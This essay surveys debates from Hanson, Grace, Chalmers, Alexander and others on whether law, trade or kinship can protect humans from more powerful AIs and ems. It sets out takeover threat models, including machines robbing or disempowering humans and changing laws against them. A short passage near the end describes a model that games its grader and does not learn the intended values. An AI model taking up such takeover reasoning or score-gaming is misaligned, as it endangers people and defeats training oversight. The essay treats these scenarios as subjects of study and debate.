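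Grace pointed out that this reasoning starts with one powerful AI dealing with one person and extends the result to many of each without justification. Under a working system of law, most powerful agents are committed to siding with anyone who is attacked. To rob a minority safely, a plotter must persuade a majority to abandon that commitment at the same time. Everyone the plotter approaches risks punishment for joining and has good reason to report the plan. Machines would face this difficulty as much as people do.

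A group that succeeded in killing or robbing another would also put itself in danger. Hanson made this point in *Let's Not Kill All the Lawyers* (2009), which he wrote the day after "Prefer Law to Values" because commenters kept raising the possibility that robots would exterminate humanity. He quoted his own 1994 essay, which argued that if short people killed all the tall people tonight, blond people might be next, and nobody could tell where the killing would end. Workers today could save money by robbing or killing retirees, but they do not. They would have to organise, the retirees would have to own enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the first robbery would make the next one easier, giving each robber more reason to fear becoming a victim.

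This fear adds another term to the inequality. If L is everything the robbers own, and p is the amount by which the robbery raises their chance of losing it, robbery pays only if

V − C − pL > D

Suppose the machines own 10,000 units and could gain 10 by trading with humans or 95 by robbing them, before counting the risk of robbery. If robbery raises the machines' chance of losing everything by two percentage points, the expected loss is 200, which leaves them 105 worse off. If it raises the chance by only half a point, the expected loss is 50, and robbery yields 45, which is still more than trade. Robbery and trade yield the same when the added risk is 0.85 percentage points. The richer the machines are, the smaller the risk that will deter them, so their wealth could help protect people who own very little.

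But p might be close to zero. As Grace noted, an agent with more power than everyone else combined does not need to fear the next round of robberies. A few agents who hold most of the power can also conspire more easily than millions can. Carlsmith later raised a similar doubt about whether law binds those with the most power. Grace thought that even if many people were powerless, they could still be safe if there were enough powerful agents to uphold the law.

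Grace was more worried about a clear line between humans and machines. Such a line would show all the machines where the robbing is likely to stop and let them expect others on their side to join in, whereas without it, a machine that helped to rob humans would have to wonder whether its own kind would be next. She therefore hoped for a wide variety of robots and mixtures of robot and human, with friendships and trade among them. She thought it would be terrible to give the two groups different laws. Her argument supports Hanson's advice about mixing and common institutions without relying on anyone's goodwill.

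Hanson observed that violence is more common between groups separated by territory or culture, and that a well-integrated minority would hear of a plot against it early, retaliate, and have friends who would resist. One commenter asked whether he thought genocide was rare, given how much of it had occurred in the past two centuries. Persecutors can single out a group within a mixed population, so integration makes such plots harder but doesn't prevent them.

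The comparison with retirees is also limited because, as Grace pointed out, people leave retirees alone partly because they care about them, so retirees' safety does not show that law alone would be enough. She suggested looking instead at people whom many others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression was that they are sometimes treated terribly but usually much better than they would be without law, though she said she had not looked into it extensively. A machine population with no compassion would be a harder test.

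### Contracts with the next generation

In a footnote to his 2010 paper, Chalmers had replied to Hanson's 2009 argument for law. He argued that an AI much more powerful than people, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

Hanson conceded in *Chalmers Reply #2* that his approach might not work in every scenario, and he offered a more specific version of it. He wanted courts to strictly enforce contracts for retirement and inheritance, so that older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He argued that if these contracts became deeply rooted in the legal system, descendants would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining the other contracts they relied on. He thought this aim was far safer and more workable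 than the ideal Chalmers had mentioned, which was to create AIs that could be proven to always have benign values and pass them on.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded that humans might have too little to offer such AIs to make the bargain worth keeping. The AIs might also have little reason to respect an existing human legal system. He noted that when indigenous and invading societies met, even a common human nature did not ensure respect for the weaker side's law. He concluded that anyone who relied on law would still have to ensure that the AIs' values fell within an appropriate range.

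Lawyers have since returned to what would make the bargain worth keeping. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model humans and AIs with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other side does, although the conflict is very damaging. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that both sides can gain from many small trades over a long period. This raises D, the value of continued dealings in Grace's inequality, and gives both humans and AIs a reason not to attack. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with humans and with one another. If so, the agents would have an interest in keeping those institutions working, though perhaps only for business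 among themselves.

AIs could also harm people without breaking any law, by changing it. A commenter on Hanson's second reply to Chalmers imagined 100 trillion AIs and 10 billion humans voting on whether to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Oxygen rusts metal and feeds fires, so the AIs would want it removed. They might subsidise oxygen for everyone already alive who needs it and charge newcomers the market price, and this would not count as robbery under the law the majority had passed.

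Hanson had seen part of this problem in 2009, when he wrote that people might prefer robots that voted like most voters, if robots could vote. But such robots would have to share, or at least act on, many of those voters' political values. Once successors help make the law, what it protects depends partly on what they want.

### "Value totalitarianism"

In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), a journal commentary on Chalmers, Hanson argued that the conflicts Chalmers foresaw between more and less capable beings were common between generations. He made the same argument more sharply in a short reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", published with it in the 2013 anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*. Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned that machines superior to humans in many abilities might destroy what people value,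 and people along with it, unless someone specifically programmed them to preserve it.

Hanson began with three long trends in which humanity's power has grown, its growth has sped up, and values have changed faster when power grew faster. Lifespans have not shortened, so each person now lives through more change and overlaps with younger, more powerful people whose values they may dislike. He quoted Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning but replaced their words about machines with "descendant", to show that it would apply equally well to biological children. He wrote that parents have always tried to pass on their values and have had modest success.

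According to Hanson, Muehlhauser and Salamon would not settle for modest success. He said they wanted descendants with a transparent design and clearly defined goals, and wanted the world to slow down until someone knew how to build them. He compared this to political totalitarianism, in which a central power closely controls social institutions to prevent unwanted political change, even if that slows economic growth. The people he called "value totalitarians" would control everything related to values to prevent unwanted changes in them, even if that meant giving up growth in humanity's powers.

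He doubted the plan could work. For it to work, AIs with a transparent design would have to come early and be efficient, and either every team would have to agree on good values or the first successful team would have to stop all the others. Even if this was possible, he distrusted the concentration of power it would take. People teach their children values, but many are horrified by the idea of brainwashing a child so thoroughly that she can no longer question them. Still, he admitted that value totalitarianism deserved a place among the options.

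This description of Muehlhauser and Salamon's view is Hanson's. The person who later posted his reply online as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"* was confident that they would not endorse it, and thought Hanson was deliberately recasting their position to make readers see it afresh. A commenter added that Hanson was wrong to say they seemed wary even of exact copies of human brains, because they meant AIs only loosely inspired by the brain. The difference matters because a copy of a person starts with that person's values, while the builders of a new kind of mind have to find a way to give it values.

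The person who posted the reply also objected to the word "descendant". Calling a computer virus or the design for a nuclear weapon humanity's child is no reason to treat it like one. Hanson would need to show that AIs resemble children in the respects that matter. The builders of an AI also cannot avoid shaping it. If choosing a design that will be friendly to humans counts as brainwashing, so does choosing one that will be unfriendly, and choosing blindly is no more respectful. This argument answers the charge of brainwashing better than it answers Hanson's worry about power. Each team may have to choose values for its own AI, but that does not mean one authority should choose for all of them.

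Another commenter thought that Hanson had underestimated how widely minds can differ. Human generations quarrel about which god to believe in or when it is right to kill an enemy, but they have not had to quarrel about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. The commenter suggested that value totalitarianism would have been much more popular if children had often had both the power and the desire to exterminate their parents. Hanson might reply that AIs will differ from people much less than this, but then the disagreement would be about facts rather than philosophy.

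## 2014 to 2016: a society of copied minds as a test case

A shared law can stop people from robbing one another, but they may still bargain away something they all want to keep, one lawful choice at a time. Alexander described how this happens in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay named after an ancient god who supposedly granted victory in war to those who burned their children.

In one of his examples, families compete for houses near good schools. Some have a second parent take a job so they can bid more, and the others must do the same or lose the houses. Prices rise, and each family ends up living about where it would have anyway, but with less time at home.

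Suppose two families compete for the better of two houses. Time at home is worth 3 to each family. Being sure of the better house is worth 5 more than an even chance of it, and being sure of the worse one is worth 5 less. If neither family takes a second job, each gets 3. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets −2. If both do, each gets 0. A second job leaves a family 2 better off whatever the other family does, so both take one and each ends up with 0 instead of 3.

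Alexander thinks the same thing can happen wherever people compete for one thing and someone finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else. He gives four reasons why it has not gone further. People sometimes have more resources than they need to survive. Bodies have limits, so even a cruel slave owner has to let his slaves sleep. Companies must please customers and attract workers. And people can restrain one another through laws, customs and agreements. Alexander expected technology to erode these protections, for instance by replacing workers or letting minds copy themselves until there were no resources to spare.

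A reply on the blog Nintil calls this too pessimistic, because Alexander seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. Whether that much goodwill is enough depends on the case. Each of the two families would turn down the second job only if it cared at least 40% as much about the other's interests as about its own. A little goodwill can do more where it helps sustain a rule that binds everyone. But over many generations, successful competitors may give up goodwill too.

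Alexander thought the process could end with a machine that maximised something worthless, or with a contest among emulated humans who copied and edited themselves. He called the second ending Hanson's nightmare, though he admitted that Hanson did not see it as one. Two years later, Hanson published a book about that scenario.

### Life among the ems

An em, as Hanson (2016) describes it in *The Age of Em*, has the memories and habits of the person whose brain was scanned to make it, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it. An employer who needs a thousand programmers can therefore copy one excellent programmer a thousand times. Talent no longer earns higher wages because even the most skilled ems can be as plentiful as any others, according to a passage from the book quoted on Econlib. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers know 1,000 useful adjustments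 to their minds, nearly all wages will fall to within about four times the cost of running an em.

At these wages ems work most of the time, perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. Most of the pay goes to copies of the 1,000 most productive originals, whom Hanson compares to heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Ems tend to be workaholics, because employers copy people who work hard and well. Most exist only for one short task. They see its end as the loss of a few hours that another copy of them will never remember, rather than as death. Though poor, they need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, and they spend their little leisure in beautiful virtual worlds.

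In Hanson's scenario, humans no longer earn wages but live on their investments, under the kind of legal protection he had recommended in 2009. His colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, questioned in a 2016 review for Econlib how long this could last. Ems live through millennia in a single human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a hundred generations would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

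The em economy is a good test of the two stances because some of the usual objections do not apply to it. Ems start out as copies of actual people, they can prosper without breaking any law, and most of them like their lives. Yet they have little time for much of what matters most to Hanson's readers. Hanson doubts that ems would completely lose any major human capacity, but he thinks they might well be less inclined towards art, sex or parenting.

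He accepts that readers who want to prevent this future may be staying true to their core values. But he asks them first to look at it "from the point of view of its typical residents", to learn what they enjoy and take pride in, and to hear what they would criticise about the present. He writes that a parent may end up disowning a child, but should first try hard to see the child's side.

Hanson asks only for a hearing, but he also has a favourable opinion of the em world. People usually judge distant futures by how warm and moral the inhabitants are, and he thinks the em world does well by that standard. He thinks it also does well when judged by the number of lives worth living, since productive people tend to be happier. He later wrote that it would probably contain more of what he values than today's world does.

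### Approving of the future in advance

In *Book Review*, Alexander agreed that our ancestors would have been as horrified by the present as some readers are by the ems. He was infuriated, though, that people often conclude from this that they would be wrong to object to anything their descendants come to value, just as their ancestors were wrong to object to racial equality and secularism.

Alexander suspects that people who approve of all future values in advance are imagining only values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a story set in an ordinary science-fiction future of starships and plenty, except that rape was legal and people thought of opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the writer for even imagining this. If they had approved of all future values in advance, they would have had to approve of these too.

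This is a good objection to anyone who endorses descendants "whatever they value" without considering what those values might be. It is a weaker objection to Hanson, who knew that the future he described would upset his readers. Alexander gave him credit for describing it anyway, but was not sure that being untroubled by it was also to his credit. The em world has little crime, enough food and full employment, but so does the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition and drug their subjects into contentment.

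Alexander found it hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world of people who are happy to work eighteen hours a day. He asked instead whether someone could admit that her values were "provincial and arbitrary" and still make any sacrifice to defend them. She can certainly go on holding them, just as the piano teacher has no reason to love music less if she learns that people love it only because of an accident of evolution.

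But an em could say the same about its love of work, and neither would have given the other a reason to give way. Alexander's talk of sacrificing blood and tears also goes well beyond regret. A person may care about losing a value because it is her own, but that does not show that she may stop other people from living without it. She would have a stronger case if she could show that nobody would benefit from the future she opposed.

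### The ascended economy

Alexander tried to describe such a future, drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, who welcomes the prospect of an economy that pursues growth for its own sake. Alexander begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its final customer is a mother who drives her child to football practice.

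The company then replaces the workers with robots, and the inventor and the chief executive with algorithms. Each change raises profits. Later an automated fund owns the company, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could go on opening mines, building factories and perhaps settling other planets, with no one left to benefit. Alexander calls this an "ascended economy".

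Alexander sees the em world as an early stage of the same process. At first ems have some leisure, but those who do without it cost less per hour of work. Hanson himself suggests that many productive ems might accept a change that reduced their sexual desire. Alexander expects employers then to apply something like a stimulant to selected parts of the brain, so that workers' minds cannot wander. An em who began to think about philosophy at work would get a larger dose. Finally, employers could take control of the brain's reward centres and make the work itself feel wonderful. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between such ems and the machines of an ascended economy.

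Many readers doubted that an economy could stop serving human purposes in this way. In *Ascended Economy?*, on Slate Star Codex, Alexander conceded much of their case. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to those companies, so every order should lead back to a human customer. Every shareholding should likewise lead back to a human owner.

Alexander could still think of ways for the connection to break. A company that makes mining robots might trade them for steel with a company that mines steel. The two could then expand indefinitely without any other customers. He did not know whether a whole economy could form a loop like this by accident.

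The connection might also weaken gradually, if each company served the next one slightly badly. Suppose there are a hundred companies between a mine and the people it ultimately serves, and each passes on 99% of what those people wanted. If the losses multiply, 37% gets through. If each passes on 95%, less than 1% does. Real customers would complain long before that, but only if they could tell which company was at fault.

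A rich person might also set up an automated charity devoted only to, say, mathematical research. Alexander thought a charity with 0.1% of the money would have a correspondingly small influence. But if it reinvested a larger fraction of its income than everyone else, its share of the money could keep growing, like that of Bostrom's growers.

Alexander described a possible route to an empty economy but did not show that it was likely. He did not think it was the worst possible future. People might live comfortably on their investments in small communities, while whatever ran the economy around them was either unconscious or in constant artificial pleasure. He expected superintelligent AI to arrive before any of this could happen.

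### Contentment as evidence

Hanson's favourable view of the em world depends partly on the ems being glad to be alive. But when someone says she is content, this is evidence of a good life only if she would have been less likely to say so had her life been bad. In terms of odds,

odds after the report = odds before × P(says content | good life) / P(says content | bad life)

Suppose that a worker's life is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 90% of people with good lives say they are content, compared with 30% of people with bad lives. If she says she is content, the chance that her life is good rises from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that her employer has adjusted her reward centres so that she would say she was content whatever her life was like. Her report is then no evidence, and the chance stays at 50%. The same report from a trillion workers with the same adjustment would add no evidence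 either.

Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good can object that these workers do feel pleasure, so their lives are good. But that argument relies on what is happening in their brains and on a theory of value, and the workers' own approval gives it no further support.

Choosing people who already love work is different from altering people so that they love it. A copy of a contented workaholic is as contented as the original, and this counts in favour of her life just as a monk's contentment counts in favour of his. But her contentment is weak evidence that the em world suits people in general, since nobody copied the people who would have hated it. Any society that chose its members this way would win their approval, as would one that designed them.

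Hanson's request is still reasonable, because he asks readers to consider the ems' criticisms as well as their contentment. An em might argue that people today waste most of their lives on things they don't enjoy. Readers can judge that argument regardless of how the em came to believe it.

Caplan thought selection would go much further than Hanson expected. In his review, he asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In a later Econlib post (2016), he argued that ems would be as docile as farm animals. An employer could make a few dozen copies of a worker, see what they achieved when their lives depended on it, and then threaten all later copies with terrible pain if they achieved less.

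Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labour, and that creative or persuasive work needs other motives. He also pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Six of the ems' twelve-hour days come to 72 hours, which is within that range, so long hours alone don't show that the ems are inhuman.

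Hanson and Caplan agreed to test *The Age of Em* on a few randomly chosen pages. By Hanson's count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan rejected 12 of 19 claims, six of them because he believed ems would be like robots. Hanson wrote that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like, and asked Caplan for evidence that robot-like workers do better in modern jobs. Hanson has the better evidence about today's jobs, but it is less relevant to employers who can rewrite their workers' motives, which today's employers cannot do.

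### Leisure and humanity

Hanson's reply to Alexander, *Alexander on Age of Em*, focuses on the ems who never stop working. Hanson thinks Alexander has a forager's taste for leisure, mistakes it for the mark of humanity, and so sees no value in people who are absorbed in their work. He cites Alexander's own working habits. He also argues that the parts of the human mind evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so engineers would do better to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. Even now, he adds, workers who attend only to their task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and understand office politics.

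This is a good answer to Alexander's remark that such ems would not be doing anything interesting with their consciousness, since a surgeon who thinks only about the operation for five hours is no less human during those hours. It also gives some reason to expect the first generations of ems to remain recognisable.

Hanson's claim does not answer Alexander's argument about where a long series of efficient changes would lead. Hanson limits it to the early em era and says he is not offering long-term assurances. If love survives because it helps people work together, it is safe only until employers find something cheaper that works as well. The ascended economy has nobody in it to work or rest, so leisure is irrelevant to what is wrong with it.

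Hanson also barely addresses the problem of altered motivation. His arguments against torture do not apply to an employer who can make obedience blissful. Calling Alexander's values those of a forager does not help either, since Alexander had already admitted that they were provincial.

Hanson returns to mind wandering in *How Human Are Meditators?*, on Overcoming Bias. Engineers might keep ems focused by weakening the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are active when the mind wanders. Experienced meditators show less activity in this network. Hanson quotes the writer Sam Harris, who reports that people are lost in thought 46.9% of the time and are less happy when their minds wander. Hanson asks whether ems with a weakened network would have reached a spiritual ideal or would instead be empty shells.

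They might be either, depending on what else was in their lives. A meditator takes up the practice for her own reasons and can go back afterwards to remembering her childhood or worrying about a friend, but an em whose employer had removed those abilities could not. According to the description Hanson quotes, the same network is also involved in understanding other people's feelings and in moral reasoning, so weakening it might remove much more than distraction.

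Hanson's best reason for optimism is that ems begin as copies of people and that human brains are too complicated to redesign quickly. This reason doesn't apply to minds that engineers build in some other way. Hanson expected ems to arrive while other forms of AI were less than halfway to human abilities. Alexander expected AI to come first, noting that the Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings. So far Alexander has been right. Belkin observes in *Lena, or the road not taken* that machine learning has produced digital intelligence, while the brain measurements needed for emulation have not arrived.

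## 2023: the argument from parents and children

An em is a copy of a person, so it is easy to see whose descendant it is. A language model is not a copy of anyone. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts human writing well, and then train it further to make it useful. In 2023, when ChatGPT was new and a petition was calling for a six-month pause in some AI research, Hanson argued that machines like this would be humanity's children all the same. His essay in Quillette makes the case in six steps:

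1. A person's "genes" are whatever parts of them code for how they and their descendants behave, whether those parts are DNA or not.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human "genes" in this sense have been in culture.
3. People are building AIs that express and value much of that culture, including laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and these AIs will pass it on to the AIs they help to build.
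4. Whatever passes on your genes is your descendant, so AIs are your descendants.
5. Natural selection favours instincts to favour one's descendants, even very different ones, over one's own generation.
6. Anyone whose instincts tell them to fight AIs for being strange is therefore making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

According to the essay's subtitle, people must free these descendants to choose what they will become.

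Hanson compares opponents of AI with people who want to forbid anyone to leave Earth. These people reason that space is much bigger than Earth, so its settlers would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone who stayed behind. Hanson accepts that once there are two populations, it can make sense for each to promote its own side. But nobody has settled in space yet, and the settlers would be descendants of people now on Earth. He thinks AIs are likewise our descendants, spreading into the space of possible minds instead of outer space.

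The comparison works best if everyone has an equal chance of sending descendants. Suppose a hundred families each make up 1% of the population. If emigrants come equally from all the families, each will have 1% of the people on Earth and 1% of the people in space, so a ban on leaving would not raise any family's share. But if only ten families can send emigrants, and the settlements grow to 99 times the population of Earth, the other ninety families fall from 90% of humanity to 0.9%. Hanson allows for this exception, though he thinks the growth of the whole economy would make up for a good deal of lost share. The exception covers much more in the case of AI, because no family passes on its DNA, and a people with a large written literature can pass on far more of its culture to a language model than a people whose stories nobody has written down.

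Someone who emigrates to Mars also stays much the same person, at least at first, whereas a lineage that moves through the space of minds changes what it is. Grace raised this point in her 2023 conversation with Hanson, which Lantz paraphrases. Hanson had suggested that a fan of Star Trek should welcome expansion, since some AIs will prefer Star Trek to Star Wars and both camps can grow. Grace replied that, on Hanson's own account, minds would change so much that they might care about neither. Hanson answered that people are making AIs in their own image, and that AIs will sincerely carry on human quarrels, including the one between Plato and Aristotle. AIs might forget some or all of them, but he regards that as a risk anyone takes by having descendants.

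### Fertile factions

Hanson thinks that hostility to AI comes from an instinct that people have extended too far. *Fertile Factions* (2023) starts with people's habit of favouring groups that resemble them in elections, office politics and disputes over which language to use, often more strongly than their personal gain would explain. Selection can produce this habit if the group is "fertile", meaning that its members have more of one's genes or memes (pieces of culture, such as songs or beliefs, that people copy from one another) than the rest of the population does. Hanson's examples include religions, nations, professions and fandoms. For example, a Methodist who helps other Methodists also helps to spread the hymns she sings.

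Favouring one's own generation over later ones, by contrast, does not usually help people spread their genes or memes, because later generations carry the same ones. Favouring men over women does not help a man spread his either, as long as reproduction needs both sexes and keeps their numbers balanced. Hanson calls such groups infertile. He includes Earth people who oppose settling space, and opponents of "mirror" humans, whose molecules would be mirror images of ours, making them immune to ordinary diseases. He also includes people who oppose AI, since free artificial minds could carry human memes and join human religions, professions and fandoms. He suspects that selection gave people loyalties to many particular fertile groups, and that people generalised these into a simple rule of favouring whatever is like them. He compares this to sexual desire, which evolved for fertile sex but extends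 to many infertile kinds.

Commenters on the post disputed some of his examples. One argued that a policy that enriches your own children and ruins the world a century later can still spread your genes, if your descendants populate the wasteland. Someone might also oppose creating mirror humans without feeling any loyalty to one shape of molecule. By Hanson's description, mirror organisms could live off sunlight and would escape all the usual predators and parasites, so the person might fear that they would crowd out ordinary life. A theory about factions can't settle whether that fear is reasonable, which is a question for biologists.

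Hanson applied the theory to his opponents in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), which he wrote after recording conversations about AI with a range of guests. He noticed that the people who worry most about AI tend to expect it to be more selfish, more deceptive, quicker to change and better at plotting a revolution, and also tend to give less moral weight to its experiences. He thinks these correlations would be puzzling unless a single attitude, partiality towards humans, explained them.

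A different starting point would produce the same pattern. An engineer who concludes that nobody yet knows how to control an AI's goals will expect more deception and faster change, and may well side with humans as a result. Hanson admits that causes run in both directions, so which came first cannot be inferred from the correlation.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge against people who fear AIs more than future humans. They do so because they think AIs are likelier to murder everyone and to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson believes both opinions are false, and infers that the extra fear must be arbitrary partiality. Carlsmith points out that this inference depends on the opinions being false, since people need no bias to fear AIs more if AIs really are more dangerous.

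### What selection favours and what people should want

Even if Hanson is right that opposing AI does nothing to spread a person's genes or memes, it is not obvious why that person should mind. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky observes that before the twentieth century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well a person spreads copies of their genes by having children and helping relatives. People also feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms. A couple who could raise nine children but use contraception and stop at two are making an evolutionary mistake in Hanson's sense, but they are not mistaken about what they want.

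Hanson makes a more careful version of the argument to Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says that it is hard for people to know what they want, so if a theory predicts that someone wants a thing, that may give them some reason to endorse wanting it. People do misread their own motives, but a theory of what they want also has to fit the evidence. If it predicts that people will welcome AIs as children, and many of them recoil, then either they have misunderstood themselves or the theory is wrong about them.

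Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher who also took part in the 2023 conversations, objected that only moral reasoning, not evolution, can establish which partialities people ought to have. Hanson replied that an evolutionary reason could be a moral one. Aaronson also distinguished wanting one's group to dominate others from wanting it to go on existing, which Hanson's theory treats alike. He argued that the first is much harder to defend and that many opponents of AI want only the second.

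Hanson's argument is stronger when he uses evolution to cast doubt on hostility to AI, because an instinct for spotting human rivals is a poor guide to machines that have not yet been built. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he argues that moral intuitions deserve less trust if they arose through historical accident or favour one's own group, and that both are true of hostility to AI.

But Hanson's own comparison with sex shows that extending an instinct beyond its original use need not be an error. An infertile couple are not wrong to desire each other, and adoptive parents are not wrong to love a child who has none of their genes. The tendency to favour one's descendants also evolved, so if an evolutionary origin discredits the fear of AIs that Hanson wants people to drop, it also discredits the affection he wants them to feel. People would then have to decide how to treat AIs by considering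 what these particular minds would be like.

### Inheriting ideas and inheriting genes

Hanson's opening definition counts everything that shapes behaviour as a gene. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, objects that this lumps together forms of inheritance that can conflict. A person carries many lineages at once, each with its own generations. DNA passes from parent to child over decades, while a joke can pass through a thousand people in an afternoon. AIs will probably inherit some of the jokes, but they won't inherit the DNA unless someone makes a considerable effort to preserve it. On this view, protest against replacement by machines is competition between lineages rather than an evolutionary mistake, and is what one would expect.

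The post adds that excreted gut bacteria would count as descendants under Hanson's definition. This example is loose, since most of what gut bacteria pass on has little to do with how their host behaves. For a better test, suppose a monk has no children but his teachings reach thousands of novices, while his sister has five children, none of whom shares her opinions. Under Hanson's definition, we cannot say which of them has more descendants until someone decides how much DNA counts compared with ideas.

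Let w be the weight a mother gives to DNA and 1 − w the weight she gives to ideas. Her child has half of her DNA and, say, 40% of her ideas. An AI has none of her DNA and 50% of her ideas. The AI is her closer descendant only if

0.5(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.4(1 − w)

which means that w must be less than 1/6. Selection does not supply a value for w. Genes spread if they are good at spreading, and so do ideas, but neither fact tells the mother which of them to identify with. Moravec, who felt no loyalty to DNA, would have set w at zero. Hanson's claim that culture now dominates human evolution may explain why people behave as they do, but it does not oblige the mother to agree with Moravec.

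Some of Hanson's earlier writing also counts against him here. In *On Evolved Values* he argued that if selection acts on bodies together with the culture that supports them, the whole package must tend to favour the reproduction of all its parts. A human being is such a package, and an AI would carry on only some of it. Hanson could reply that culture will separate from the human body once there is a better carrier. Perhaps it will, but while selection might then favour the culture, it would no longer favour the people who used to carry it.

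It is also hard to say when an AI has inherited an idea. Hanson put a version of this problem to Grace. Someone might not mind losing a particular song as long as people still like hip hop. She might not mind losing hip hop as long as there is music, or even music as long as there is something else that is complex and difficult, rewards skill and gives enjoyment. It troubled him that there is no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that a person has reason to preserve whatever she does value. The more broadly people describe what they want to preserve, the less an AI needs to have in common with them to qualify as an heir. Under the broadest description, the piano teacher's great-grandchildren, who see no use for music, might qualify if they took pleasure in some difficult skill of their own.

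Mowshowitz said that AIs would never have our genes. Hanson replied that they could inherit our memes, some of our design features and key choices such as democracy over autocracy, but Mowshowitz said that nobody knew how to pass on even these broad features. Hanson thought that human-made AIs would at least resemble us more than AIs made by an alien race would. Mowshowitz was not sure of that either if the builders built them badly. Even if Hanson was right, human-made AIs could still care about nothing that we care about.

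Hanson expected commerce to do much to instill human values in AIs. Lantz paraphrases him as saying that AIs sell best if they act as though they share human values, and that children acquire their parents' values in much the same way, by acting as though they hold them until they actually do.

However, training might instil something other than our values. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model could score well because it holds the values that training is meant to instil, or because it has learned to produce whatever earns a high score. It might behave the same way during training in both cases, but in the second it would not have inherited our values.

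### A stricter standard than for grandchildren

Hanson's most persuasive charge, which does not depend on evolution, is that people readily accept children and grandchildren with different values and practices but demand far more conformity and allegiance from AIs. This is Lantz's paraphrase of what Hanson tells Mowshowitz. Hanson had made a similar complaint in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023). He expected human culture to change so much and so fast that future people would not share our values even if nobody ever built an AI. One of the few remaining differences between AIs and these future people was that AIs come from "metal and math" and people from sex and parenting, and he asked whether that could matter so much. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* he adds that people teach their children when they are young and then leave them free to change the culture, but many are horrified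 at the thought of giving digital minds the same freedom.

Mowshowitz accepts part of the criticism, agreeing that he demands more of AIs, and he thinks this partiality is good. But he also says he would be very upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects AIs to. If so, he is applying the same standard to both and expecting different results. Similarly, a mother may ask a stranger, but not her sister, for references before leaving her baby with them. She requires both to keep the baby safe, but she already knows a great deal about her sister.

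People know a great deal about their grandchildren too, even before they are born. A couple's child will have a human brain, built from a mixture of their genes, so she won't have just any possible mind. She will almost certainly feel pain, want company, learn a language and get bored, without her parents having to arrange any of this. They can shape the rest by teaching her, with the modest success Hanson himself describes. When they later leave her free, she will still have all the traits she inherited and shares with them.

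The builders of an AI have no such inheritance to rely on. Their choices of design, data and rewards help determine whether the machine will have anything like boredom or affection, even if they give the matter no thought. As the critic who posted Hanson's 2012 reply had noted, choosing blindly is no more respectful than choosing with care. So when Hanson asks for AIs to have the freedom that children have, the comparison is incomplete, because parents have never had to decide what kind of mind their child would start with.

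A commenter on *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* describes a robot housekeeper that wants nothing except clean houses. The commenter writes that the robot might well deserve moral concern, but that this is no reason to want a future in which every mind's values descend from the robot's. A Stone Age hunter who saw the modern world would find it mostly incomprehensible. She would still notice families, love and beauty, and might decide she could care about this future, but she would not think the same of a planet of spotless, empty houses.

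Hanson has a good reply to examples like this. He told Aaronson that it is unfair to compare the strangest AIs of the far future with the humans of today, and that AIs should be compared with humans of the same period. In the near term both will be familiar, and in the far future humans may be very strange too. He said that even a world inhabited only by brain emulations would eventually become strange, with no obvious limit. Anyone who accepts this must explain why human descendants would stay within bounds if artificial ones would not. One reason is that humans share the same kind of brain, but genetic engineering and brain emulation could end that.

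The remaining issue is the speed of change. Aaronson thought people could accept a future that differed greatly from the present if each generation differed from the last by about 1%, but not one that arrived like an alien invasion. He has almost nothing in common with himself at age two, but he identifies with that child through all the selves in between. Hanson answered that AI will also change continuously, with each version much like the one before.

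Small changes can still add up quickly. Suppose each human generation, or each new version of an AI, loses 1% of what the previous one cared about. Half is gone after about 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. That takes more than 1,700 years if a human generation is 25 years, but less than 35 years if a new version of an AI appears every six months. A person could then see half of what she valued disappear within her lifetime, without a sudden break between any two versions.

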